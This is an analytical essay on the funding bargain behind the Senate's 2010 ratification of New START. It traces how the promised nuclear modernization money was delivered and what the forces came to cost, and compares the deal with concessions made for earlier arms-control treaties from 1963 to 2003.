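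Alexander thought it was common sense to link the treaty to the money. If the country was going to have fewer warheads, he said, it should not be left with "a collection of wet matches". Kyl agreed, but also insisted that modernization was independent of the treaty. These positions are compatible, because someone can believe both that the laboratories need rebuilding whatever happens and that it would be reckless to cut the arsenal without rebuilding them. On this view, the money removes an objection to the treaty but isn't a reason to support it, so Kyl could demand the spending, welcome it and still vote no without contradicting himself. Thune, who also voted no, said that modernization was needed in any event but had become "a condition in order to have a treaty".

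This argument's weak point is that the treaty cut so little. Kyl told the Senate that the remaining warheads had to work because there was no backup "sitting in a storeroom". Minutes later, Corker said the United States had 3,500 warheads in its stockpile besides the 1,550 it could deploy. Corker reasonably wanted to modernize those too, but with so many in reserve, the treaty itself did not make modernization urgent.

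Lugar saw the result as a deal that benefited both sides. He told the Senate that its review had produced "a much stronger American political consensus" for modernization and missile defense, and that this consensus would be harder to maintain without the treaty. Kerry said the administration was correcting years of neglect. If they were right, Republicans who cared most about the laboratories had a practical reason to vote yes.

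But the consensus was weaker than Lugar suggested. Dorgan accepted Kyl's amendment but asked where the money would come from when the government was borrowing 40 cents of every dollar it spent. Kyl admitted that senators had not had enough contact with members of the House, who would have to approve the money every year.

The speeches and votes cannot show whether the May plan would have been enough. Corker and Isakson had supported the treaty in committee when the offer was $80 billion. Three months later, after the offer had grown by more than $5 billion, both were still publicly undecided. They may have needed the increase, or been holding out for further concessions.

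## Was the promised modernization delivered, and what did it come to cost?

Congress provided most of the promised money for warheads and the weapons complex, but later than planned. From 2011 to 2016, appropriations for Weapons Activities were about 94 percent of the November 2010 plan, and have since risen far above it. The NNSA never built CMRR, the plutonium building. It is still building UPF, the uranium plant, which was supposed to be working by 2020. The Congressional Budget Office now expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, but probably only a small part of that results from the 2010 bargain.

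### The first six budgets

The table compares the plan for Weapons Activities with what Obama requested and what Congress provided, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | November 2010 plan | Request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.7–7.0 |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.5, then cut to 6.9 |
| 2014 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 2015 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 2016 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
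| Six years | 48.5 | 47.2 | 45.6–45.9 |

Some of these appropriations were calculated from reported changes. For example, the House Appropriations Committee's *FY 2014 Omnibus* (2014) put the 2014 amount $268 million above the amount Congress enacted for 2013 and $874 million above what remained after automatic cuts, which gives the two figures for 2013. The 2015 figure comes from a similar comparison in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY2016 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill Omnibus Agreement Summary*.

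Obama requested the planned amounts for the first two years. Michael Turner, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces, said at a November 2011 hearing that he was pleased about this (House Armed Services Committee, *The Current Status and Future Direction for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, 2012). From 2013 to 2015, Obama requested $300 million to $500 million a year less than planned. Over the six years, his requests fell $1.3 billion short of the plan, and Congress provided $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion less than he requested, so the president and Congress were each responsible for roughly half of the shortfall.

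Congress made the first cuts. On 11 February 2011, six days after the treaty entered into force, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee introduced a spending bill that gave Weapons Activities $312 million less than Obama had requested for that year. House Republicans also cut almost $600 million from the 2012 request (Reif 2013, *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding*). Both times, the final law restored part of the money.

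In August 2011, Congress passed the Budget Control Act, which limited federal spending for a decade. To comply, the Pentagon planned to reduce the growth of its budget by $487 billion over ten years. The act also provided for automatic cuts, called sequestration, if Congress could not agree on further savings. Congress did not agree, and the cuts took effect on 1 March 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). They reduced funding for Weapons Activities by about $600 million that year and left the account $1 billion below the plan.

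The administration also seems to have pushed less hard for the funding once it had the treaty. In September 2010 it persuaded Congress to exempt the weapons budget from a stopgap spending law, but it did not ask for an exemption when Congress passed another a year later. Turner complained about this and suspected that the White House budget office had weakened the NNSA's testimony in favor of the full request. The tighter budget in 2011 may explain some of the change, but the administration also no longer needed 67 Senate votes to ratify the treaty.

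Turner also feared that appropriators would spend the Defense Department's contribution to the NNSA's modernization work on water projects at home. The department had agreed in May 2010 to put in $5.7 billion of its own budget, and had since promised $2.6 billion more.

By 2016 the annual budget had caught up with the plan. Frank Klotz, then head of the NNSA, told senators that the 2016 request exceeded the limits in the Budget Control Act but was necessary (Klotz, 2015), and Congress funded the request in full. According to *Energy and Water Development* (Medalia, 2015), the NNSA had by then moved its counterterrorism programs to another account. If they had stayed, the 2016 figure would probably have been a little above the plan.

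Congress provided $9.2 billion for 2017, more than planned. In Obama's last budget, the administration expected to request $9.7 billion, $9.9 billion and $10.1 billion for the following three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2016). Those amounts would have brought the ten-year total to between $84 billion and $85 billion, within $2 billion of what Obama had promised. Congress gave the Trump administration more than that, so the account received more dollars over the decade than planned. But the money came later, when each dollar bought less, and it did not buy everything in the plan.

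### CMRR and UPF

In February 2012 the administration asked for no money to build CMRR and put off the project for at least five years. The delay became permanent, and the NNSA has relied on other buildings for the work.

One reason for the delay, Reif writes, was that two of the administration's other promises, UPF and the work on the B61 bomb, had become so expensive that they left no room in the budget for CMRR. House appropriators had already cut CMRR's 2012 funding by a third, and both chambers' appropriations committees then supported the delay.

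At hearings that March, reported in the Arms Control Association's *GOP Raps Obama on Nuclear Budget*, Jeff Sessions objected that without CMRR the NNSA could not meet a Defense Department requirement to make 50 to 80 pits, or plutonium cores, a year. Tom D'Agostino, who ran the NNSA, answered that it could already make 10 to 20 a year, which would be enough for the next decade. He planned to use existing facilities at Los Alamos and in Nevada and California, and expected to save $1.3 billion over five years. That month, a National Academy of Sciences panel supported part of his case, finding that the NNSA could make at least 40 pits a year by modifying one existing building at Los Alamos at relatively modest cost.

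D'Agostino was talking about only ten years, and the problem lasted longer. The law now requires the NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year, and the agency wants to reach that number as close to 2030 as possible. CMRR would have supported pit production with laboratory work, but the NNSA would still have needed somewhere to make the pits, so the 80-pit requirement does not prove that canceling the building was a mistake.

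UPF survived, although its cost had also risen sharply. At a March 2012 hearing, Dianne Feinstein complained that the estimate had grown from $600 million to $6 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2014). Most of that growth was already known, since the November 2010 plan had allowed for a cost that high. Obama requested $340 million for the project in 2013, an increase of $180 million.

The original design for the Uranium Processing Facility (UPF) was one very large building. In 2014, after a review, the NNSA divided the project into several smaller buildings and promised to finish them by 2025 for no more than $6.5 billion. It missed the date, and the Congressional Research Service lists UPF among the projects still under construction in July 2026. At that time, a House committee was proposing to authorize more money for UPF than the NNSA had requested.

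The two buildings were the most specific part of Obama's promise. He certified that he intended to speed up the design of one, CMRR, and then request full funding. A year later, he postponed it for five years. Engineers had not finished the design, so the project never reached the stage at which he was to request full funding. The delay is hard to reconcile with the intention he certified, though he may well have meant it at the time.

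### The charge of broken faith

In February 2012, Kyl accused the administration of breaking faith with Republicans who had voted for the treaty. Heritage Action's *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops* (2012), a post by the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, quotes a report that Kyl thought the new budget "effectively" eliminated the promised money. Kyl also suggested that Obama was using the deficit as an excuse to make the nuclear reductions he had always wanted. Lamar Alexander, who had voted for the treaty, told the Senate he doubted it would have been ratified without the promise of modernization.

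Kyl was exaggerating. D'Agostino told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the 2013 request was $7.58 billion (D'Agostino, 2012), about $300 million less than the plan, but 5 percent more than Congress had provided for 2012 and about $1.2 billion more than in 2010. Sessions, who was angry about CMRR, conceded that the Defense Department had kept its commitment on delivery systems "with minimal change".

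In December 2010 Feinstein was one of the four senior appropriators who pledged their long-term commitment to the November plan. Fifteen months later, as chair of the subcommittee that wrote the weapons budget, she defended the 2013 request as "more than sufficient", though it was below that plan. She had good reasons to worry about overruns, but her change of position shows that a personal pledge could guarantee little.

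One of the two main arguments made by Obama's defenders was that the administration had never presented its figures as final. The *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* described the earlier projections as "a snapshot in time" and not a "fixed in stone" judgment of what a project would cost. Reif quotes this passage as a warning that the plan could change.

A senator reading the passage in November 2010 would have expected later changes to be increases, though the wording allows for changes in either direction. At the time, the administration was explaining why its estimates had risen since May, and it was about to offer more money.

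The other argument was that Congress had passed the Budget Control Act with votes from both parties, and that House Republicans had begun the cuts. Senator Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, said that falling short of a 2010 target was reasonable in the circumstances. This is a good defense of the smaller appropriations but a weaker one of the smaller requests, because the senators who bargained with Obama had wanted protection from this kind of budget pressure. His promise to treat Weapons Activities like defense spending was little help, since the act also limited defense spending.

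The Senate Republican Policy Committee said in March 2012 that Obama had broken his promise by "significantly underfunding" modernization. The charge of underfunding is fair for 2013 to 2015, and the shortfall was significant for the CMRR plutonium facility. But for the account as a whole, his requests over six years came within 3 percent of the plan.

### What Congress wrote into law

Condition 9 of the Senate's resolution required the president to report within 60 days if Congress provided less money than the plan called for. According to congressional staff quoted by the Arms Control Association, the report on the 2012 appropriation was due at the end of February 2012, and the administration had not sent it by 28 March. Obama had delegated the task on 16 March to the secretaries of defense and energy, who were to consult the secretary of state on whether remaining in the treaty was still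 in the national interest.

Some House Republicans wanted a stronger remedy. On 8 March, Turner and seven colleagues introduced H.R. 4178, which would have withheld money for reducing deployed nuclear weapons until Obama certified that modernization was receiving the funding in the 1251 report. The bill would have given the House some control over a treaty on which it had no vote. It would also have created a risk that the United States would violate the treaty because Congress had not funded a laboratory. Congress did not enact the bill.

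Congress did enact a milder rule, now in Title 10 of the U.S. Code as section 494. It first passed the provision on 31 December 2011 and rewrote the part about shortfalls in January 2013. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear force reductions* sets out how it worked while New START was in force:

1. The president determines that an appropriation is below the November 2010 plan, or that the plan will cost more than expected.
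2. Within 60 days he sends Congress a report much like the one in condition 9. He must also explain why the modernization dates in the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review no longer apply.
3. If he has sent such a report and then decides to reduce the number of deployed warheads, he must notify Congress at least 60 days before he starts.

The law removed one ambiguity in condition 9 by naming the November plan, and it specified which committees should receive the report. It also linked money to reductions for the first time, though only through a two-month delay. But the process began only if the president determined that there was a shortfall, which gave him some control over when it started. The United States still met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

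Section 495 of the code applies the same idea to delivery systems. Each year the president must certify whether plans for the bomber, the missiles and the submarine are funded at or above the levels in the November 2010 plan.

In December 2014 Congress also required the Defense Department to keep every missile silo then in use ready to hold a missile for as long as the treaty lasted, even if its missile was removed. Senators Mike Enzi and John Barrasso of Wyoming had tried and failed in 2010 to add protection for the missile force to the resolution of ratification. The 2014 requirement gave senators from missile states part of what they had wanted, through ordinary legislation and at a time when they had no treaty vote to bargain over.

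### From $400 billion to $946 billion

The defense act of January 2013 also required the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the ten-year cost of nuclear forces, which it now does every two years. Its estimates since 2017 are as follows.

| Published | Years covered | Estimate | Increase over previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $400 billion | |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $494 billion | $94 billion |
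| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $634 billion | $140 billion |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | $756 billion | $122 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $946 billion | $190 billion |

These figures overstate how much the price of the same work has risen. Each new estimate drops two years and adds two later ones, when the government will be building more submarines, missiles and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* attributes part of the increase in its estimate to this growth in activity. General inflation has also raised the figures.

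Much of the total is for running the forces. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) divides the $946 billion like this:

- $357 billion to operate and sustain nuclear forces and for other support;
- $309 billion to modernize delivery systems and the weapons they carry;
- $72 billion to modernize the facilities and equipment of the weapons complex;
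- $79 billion to modernize communications and early-warning systems;
- $129 billion for costs likely to exceed the departments' budgets.

In 2010 Obama promised about $85 billion for Weapons Activities and "well over $100 billion" for delivery systems, or at least $185 billion over ten years. The 2025 estimate includes communications, early warning and an allowance for overruns, which that total did not. Without them it would be $738 billion, about four times Obama's figure. The comparison is still rough, because the 2025 estimate also includes shorter-range weapons and uses the higher prices of a later decade.

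### The missile, the submarine and the bomber

The largest surprise was the land-based missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *Modernizing the Triad on a Tight Budget*, in late 2011 the Air Force was still studying whether to build a successor to Minuteman III and had no cost estimate for one. It later chose a new missile, Sentinel. In July 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for the program from about $78 billion to about $141 billion, an 81 percent increase, and warned of a several-year delay. Most of the increase was for silos, control centers and cables. Breaking Defense names Sentinel as a main cause of the rise in the Congressional Budget Office's 2025 estimate.

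The Pentagon allowed Sentinel to continue but withdrew its approval for full development until the Air Force had restructured the program. Congress has since asked for a report on how the government will oversee the contractors, due within 60 days of any revised approval. The Air Force must keep Minuteman III, first deployed in 1970, in service beyond the 2030 retirement date it had in mind when the Senate voted on New START.

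The new Columbia-class submarine was supposed to begin patrols in 2029. To save $4.3 billion over five years, the administration postponed the first purchase by two years in its 2013 budget, which moved the first patrol to 2031. A Navy review in 2024 found that the shipyards would deliver the first boat 12 to 16 months late. In 2011, estimates for buying the fleet ranged from just under $50 billion to nearly $90 billion. By 2024, the Navy expected to pay more than $120 billion for twelve submarines, though some of the difference is inflation.

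The B-21 bomber has stayed closest to its early price. In 2011, the Air Force planned to buy 80 to 100 aircraft at $550 million each, with the first in service around 2025. When it unveiled the B-21 in December 2022, it estimated the price at $692 million each in 2022 dollars, about the same after inflation. The aircraft first flew in November 2023. The Air Force also wants it for conventional bombing, so it would probably have bought a new bomber even if it had given up nuclear weapons on aircraft.

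### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the programs continued. That spring, the NNSA requested $27.4 billion for Weapons Activities in fiscal year 2027. Congress had provided $20.4 billion for 2026 and, in a separate 2025 law, another $3.9 billion that the agency expected to spend mostly in 2026. The 2027 request is almost a third of what Obama promised for ten years.

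In 2009, Republican senators asked for one modern replacement warhead and failed to get it. The NNSA is now working on seven warhead programs. The Congressional Research Service also describes a Senate committee's bill to authorize up to two new or modified nuclear weapons, and a House committee's bill to require production of at least 180 plutonium pits a year by 2050.

Most of the legal links between the treaty and the budget expired with the treaty. The reporting rule in section 494 and the requirement to preserve silos applied only while New START was in force. The annual certification in section 495 has no end date and still uses the 2010 spending plan as its standard, which today's far larger budgets should easily meet.

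Treaty supporters accepted spending on equipment that would last much longer than the limits on Russia. The treaty was in force for 15 years, which senators knew was the maximum when they voted. The Navy expects to operate its new submarines until about 2075. A president who needs votes for another treaty cannot offer the same submarines again and may have to offer something else while the country is still paying for them.

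### How much of the cost goes back to 2010?

The money Obama most clearly added because of the treaty was the $5.4 billion to $6.2 billion in the November 2010 plan. Even the total increase, compared with holding spending at the 2011 level for ten years, was only about $16 billion. Sentinel's estimated cost rose by about $63 billion in 2024 alone, roughly four times as much. If the Senate had approved New START without promised funding, the Air Force would still have had old missiles and would probably have made the same mistakes about the cost of silos.

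The United States had to spend a great deal in any case because its nuclear forces were aging. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2026* (2017) noted that existing forces were reaching the end of their service life and that the country had built no new nuclear weapons or delivery systems for many years. The Navy had already extended the life of its Ohio-class submarines from 30 years to 42, and the first were due to retire in 2027. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that work the NNSA had deferred contributed to a "bow wave", a sharp rise in the money it would need later. The tight budgets after 2011 may therefore have made some later budgets larger.

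But old submarines do not have to be replaced one for one, and the bargain may have made a smaller force less likely. In 2011 analysts were discussing eight or ten new submarines instead of twelve, 200 to 300 land-based missiles instead of about 420, and bombers without nuclear weapons. Eight submarines could have carried the same 768 warheads as twelve, with six on each missile instead of four, though the Navy could not have kept as many boats at sea. By then Obama had certified that he intended to modernize or replace all three kinds of delivery system. Dropping one would have looked like a broken promise, as soon became clear in the argument over CMRR.

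It is hard to say how much this commitment mattered. Obama had endorsed keeping all three legs of the nuclear triad in his Nuclear Posture Review in April 2010, before most of the bargaining, and his certification did not specify numbers of submarines or missiles. Presidents Trump and Biden, who had made no promises to the senators of 2010, also kept the triad. The political effect was probably greatest during Obama's presidency, when he was considering further reductions and the budget was tightest.

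Changes abroad explain some of what the United States has added since. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in 2023. China has greatly enlarged its arsenal. These events strengthened support for existing programs and led to new ones. Obama's posture review had given up nuclear cruise missiles on submarines, which Turner criticized at the 2011 hearing. In 2026 the NNSA was developing a warhead for a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, and the House Armed Services Committee wanted to authorize more money for the warhead than the agency had requested. The new missile cannot have been part of the New START bargain, because Obama was retiring its predecessor when he made the deal.

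## Did earlier arms treaties carry a similar price?

They usually did. Kennedy in 1963, Nixon in 1972, Carter in 1979 and Clinton in the 1990s all promised new weapons, tests or military spending to win support for agreements limiting nuclear arms. The Senate approved Kennedy's and Nixon's agreements, never voted on Carter's and rejected Clinton's. In 2003 it unanimously approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, although he had offered nothing comparable.

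| Agreement | President | What skeptics asked for | What the president offered | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | More underground tests, strong laboratories, readiness to resume other tests, better detection | All four, in writing | 80–19 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | New weapons, and equal limits in the next treaty | A new submarine and bomber, and support for the demand for equality | 88–2 |
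| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Defense budgets growing 4 to 5 percent faster than inflation | Growth of about 4 percent | None |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | Money to maintain warheads without testing, and six safeguards | Both | 48–51 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Stronger verification | Nothing comparable | 95–0 |

### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

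The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests. Miller (1984) writes in *Politics over Promise* that Kennedy accepted a partial ban because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to support a full one, and did not expect the Senate to approve it without their backing. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) instead attributes the partial ban to a dispute with the Soviet Union over how to monitor underground tests. Both explanations could be true, since it would have been hard to persuade the Chiefs to accept a ban that the United States could not monitor.

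Even the limited treaty worried them. They feared it would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to relax its guard, so they made their support conditional on four measures, which they called safeguards:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
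- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

None of this was in the treaty. The Senate's leaders, the Democrat Mike Mansfield and the Republican Everett Dirksen, asked the president to confirm his policy in writing. Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*. He promised the money and staff for underground testing, and strategic forces that could destroy any aggressor even after a surprise attack. Some of the other assurances required no spending, such as the statement that the treaty did not mean recognizing East Germany.

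The Congressional Research Service credits the letter with helping to win over Dirksen and, through him, the Senate. Dirksen's support certainly helped. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, recounts that he declared his support on the day a Senate subcommittee published a hostile report, and so weakened the report's effect. But Time magazine reported that only the size of the majority had been in serious doubt. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes and got 80, so 15 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. The letter probably made a likely victory larger and safer.

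Barry Goldwater of Arizona, who opposed the treaty, wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Cuba first, and had said that this would make the treaty acceptable even to its harshest critics. According to Time's *Some Thoughts on Destiny*, he then admitted that he would vote no even if the troops left. Kyl was more careful in 2010, when he asked for money without ever promising his vote.

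The government kept the promise to test underground. During the hearings, the administration said it would expand underground testing beyond its existing plans for fiscal year 1964, and several witnesses warned that the treaty might speed up the arms race. In 1971 a senior Pentagon official credited underground tests with making two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, far more effective than they would otherwise have been. But President Ford reduced the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress prohibited any spending on that readiness in 1993.

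The 1963 safeguards did not mention weapons plants or delivery systems. The Congressional Research Service suggests that they didn't need to, because the United States was then deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines, and its plants were straining to make enough warheads. By 2009 many of those plants were out of date, and the same analysis proposed adding a safeguard for them if the Senate took up a test ban again. New START reached the Senate first, and the plants became a large part of the bargain over its ratification.

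### SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites. The Interim Agreement restricted the building of new land-based and submarine missile launchers for five years and left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States.

Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs made support for new weapons a "fairly explicit condition" of backing the agreements, according to Miller. Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber and to raise other parts of the defense budget. In *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study of the concessions presidents make for arms treaties, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz do not think this was much of a concession. Nixon had asked Congress for more Trident money before the agreements were complete, and his national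 security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said the administration had been "determined to do anyway" what the Chiefs demanded. Like Obama with his weapons budget, Nixon already wanted to spend much of the money.

Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat from Washington state, disliked the unequal numbers. Nixon backed Jackson's amendment requiring equality in any later treaty. He gave up little by doing so, because the amendment restricted whoever negotiated the next agreement and did not change this one.

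The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to both chambers as an executive agreement, which did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. It passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. The new weapons can hardly explain such margins. In January 1972, before the Chiefs made their last-minute demand, the White House was already hearing that no more than 20 senators would vote no.

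The Chiefs may have gained more from what the agreements left out. Miller writes that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because Laird and the Chiefs opposed one and would have wanted too much in return for supporting it. Kissinger blamed the Soviet Union for the lack of serious talks on a ban. Between 1971 and 1980, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled. Leaving a weapon out of an agreement can satisfy the same skeptics as a side payment, but it differs from one because it changes the terms of the agreement itself.

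### SALT II

Early in his presidency Carter canceled the B-1, one of the weapons Nixon had promised in 1972. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the decision "politically costly", because critics took it as evidence that Carter was soft on defense. In June 1979 Carter signed SALT II, which set broader limits than SALT I, and critics made the same complaint about it.

That month Carter also approved full development of the MX, a large new land-based missile. The timing suggests he wanted to reassure the Joint Chiefs and the Senate, but the approval was not purely a concession, because the military had been working on the missile for much of the decade. An anonymous Pentagon official, quoted by Kreps and colleagues, wrote that the administration had obtained the Chiefs' support through "a silent bargaining process".

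This time the Chiefs' support was not enough. Carter failed to win over Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, or Jackson, who compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Carter turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose lead many colleagues followed on military matters. Nunn said in July that he could support the treaty in return for a much larger defense budget. On 2 August he and two other senators asked for defense spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested.

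Carter resisted in public, conceded part of the increase in October and announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December. He later said Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract the promise. The increase also risked support among senators who favored arms control, three of whom had urged Carter in March not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building more of the weapons it did not cover. Carter's aides also worried about appearing to buy votes when inflation was high. Obama lost no Democratic votes on New START over the money.

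Foreign crises then cut the bargaining short. In August the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's hearings, and in November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. Carter gave up on a vote, and the Senate never held one.

Kreps and colleagues argue that Carter came close to winning ratification. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believed the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid to late August. Miller thinks approval was less likely because of the level of domestic opposition. In his account, even senators who sympathized with the treaty were glad to avoid voting on it once they saw how strongly the public opposed it.

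The evidence that Carter came close to winning ratification is mixed. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November, but by only 9 votes to 6. A year earlier, a White House adviser had calculated that Carter needed to convert 20 of 24 undecided senators. Nunn was reportedly leaning toward voting yes, but on 17 December, five days after Carter announced the larger budget, he joined 18 other senators in a letter complaining that the United States was falling behind militarily. It is therefore unclear whether the 4 percent increase would have been enough even if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan.

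### The defeat of 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that Kennedy had promised to continue. Clinton announced six safeguards in August 1995, a year before he signed it. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* reproduces the version he sent to the Senate in 1997. Three resemble the old promises on laboratories, detection and readiness to test again. Another covers intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. In place of underground tests, Clinton promised stockpile stewardship, a program that uses computer simulation and laboratory experiments to check whether old warheads still work. Under the sixth, he would be prepared to leave the treaty if his advisers could no longer vouch for an important type of warhead.

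Stewardship cost about $4.5 billion a year, and the people who depended on it wanted more certainty. When questioned, the directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the program and the Senate adopted the safeguards. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs also supported ratification "with the safeguards package".

The Senate adopted the safeguards by unanimous consent as conditions in the resolution of ratification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who led the opposition, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, 19 votes short of the required two-thirds.

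Opponents could accept the safeguards and still oppose the treaty because the safeguards did not answer their main objections. They doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or trust its warheads forever without testing. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, pointed out that stewardship would not be fully working for another ten years. Senators were therefore being asked to accept a permanent ban in exchange for a program that had not yet been proven, and more money could not speed up that proof by much.

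How the vote came about also left little room to bargain. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* explains that Helms had refused for two years to take up the treaty. When Democrats threatened to hold up other business, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, surprised them by offering a quick vote, confident that he could defeat the treaty. The two parties agreed to 18 hours of debate and one amendment each, so Clinton could not negotiate the resolution with individual senators as Obama later did. When 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, a small group of conservatives, including Kyl, refused.

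Clinton had also made his offer four years before the Senate voted on the treaty. Congress had set up the stewardship program even earlier, in 1993. A senator who liked the program could reasonably expect it to continue whether or not the treaty passed, and it did. The Congressional Research Service counts $68.9 billion in appropriations for Weapons Activities from fiscal year 1996 through 2008, slightly more than presidents had requested.

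Local spending did not save the test ban treaty either. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whose state has two of the three weapons laboratories, preferred to delay the vote but ultimately voted no. Richard Lugar, who would later lead the Republican case for New START, also voted no. Seven of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START were already in the Senate in 1999, and all seven voted against the test ban: Bennett, Cochran, Collins, Gregg, Lugar, Snowe and Voinovich. Both treaties came with money for the laboratories. But the seven had more time to study New START, and it restricted the United States less, since it expired after ten years and allowed every kind of modernization. These differences probably mattered more to them than the money did.

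The United States has still not ratified the test ban.

### The Moscow Treaty

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002 after about five months of negotiation. It lowered the limit on deployed warheads but had no inspections of its own, and neither country had to destroy the weapons it removed from deployment.

Most of the criticism came from Democrats who wanted a stricter treaty. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". He tried to strengthen its verification and lost, 45 to 50. The administration replied that inspections under the old START treaty would be sufficient, and that it had already committed $1 billion to help Russia secure dismantled weapons. Bush made no new concession. Kerry and his allies had little leverage because they preferred a weak treaty to none. The Senate approved the treaty 95 to 0 in March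 2003.

Bush's record may have made concessions unnecessary. Republicans who wanted missile defenses had no need to bargain for them with a president who withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the same year he signed the Moscow Treaty. Kreps and colleagues compare the Moscow Treaty with New START because both made modest cuts and let each side keep the warheads it took off its missiles, yet Obama had to concede much more. The comparison is useful but inexact, because New START included a new inspection system for senators to examine, and Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia had made them more suspicious of Moscow.

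### The treaty votes compared

Kreps and colleagues list the votes on the main arms agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. The votes on nuclear agreements are below, with several of their figures corrected. The percentages are shares of the senators in each party who voted yes or no.

| Agreement | President who signed | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
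| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (D) | 80–19, 1963 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | Johnson (D) | 88–0, 1967 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Johnson (D) | 83–15, 1969 | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon (R) | 88–2, 1972 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Nixon (R) | 88–2, 1972 | 96% | 100% |
| SALT II | Carter (D) | None | – | – |
| INF Treaty, on medium-range missiles | Reagan (R) | 93–5, 1988 | 98% | 91% |
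| Two treaties limiting the size of underground tests | Nixon and Ford (R) | 98–0, 1990 | 100% | 100% |
| START | George H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6, 1992 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | George H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4, 1996 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton (D) | 48–51, 1999 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush (R) | 95–0, 2003 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | Obama (D) | 71–26, 2010 | 100% | 33% |

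Their table dates the Senate's vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to 1970, but the roll call in Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 16* is from 13 March 1969. The table also dates the START vote to 1994, under Clinton, but the Senate voted in 1992, while Bush was president. It lists the Moscow Treaty vote as 94 to 0 in 2002, though their text correctly gives 95 to 0 in 2003.

The error about New START matters more. The paper's table shows 90 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans in favor, but the true figures are 100 and 33 percent. The gap between the parties was therefore 67 percentage points instead of 58. The corrected figures show a more partisan vote, which helps the paper's argument that Democratic presidents have a harder time with ratification.

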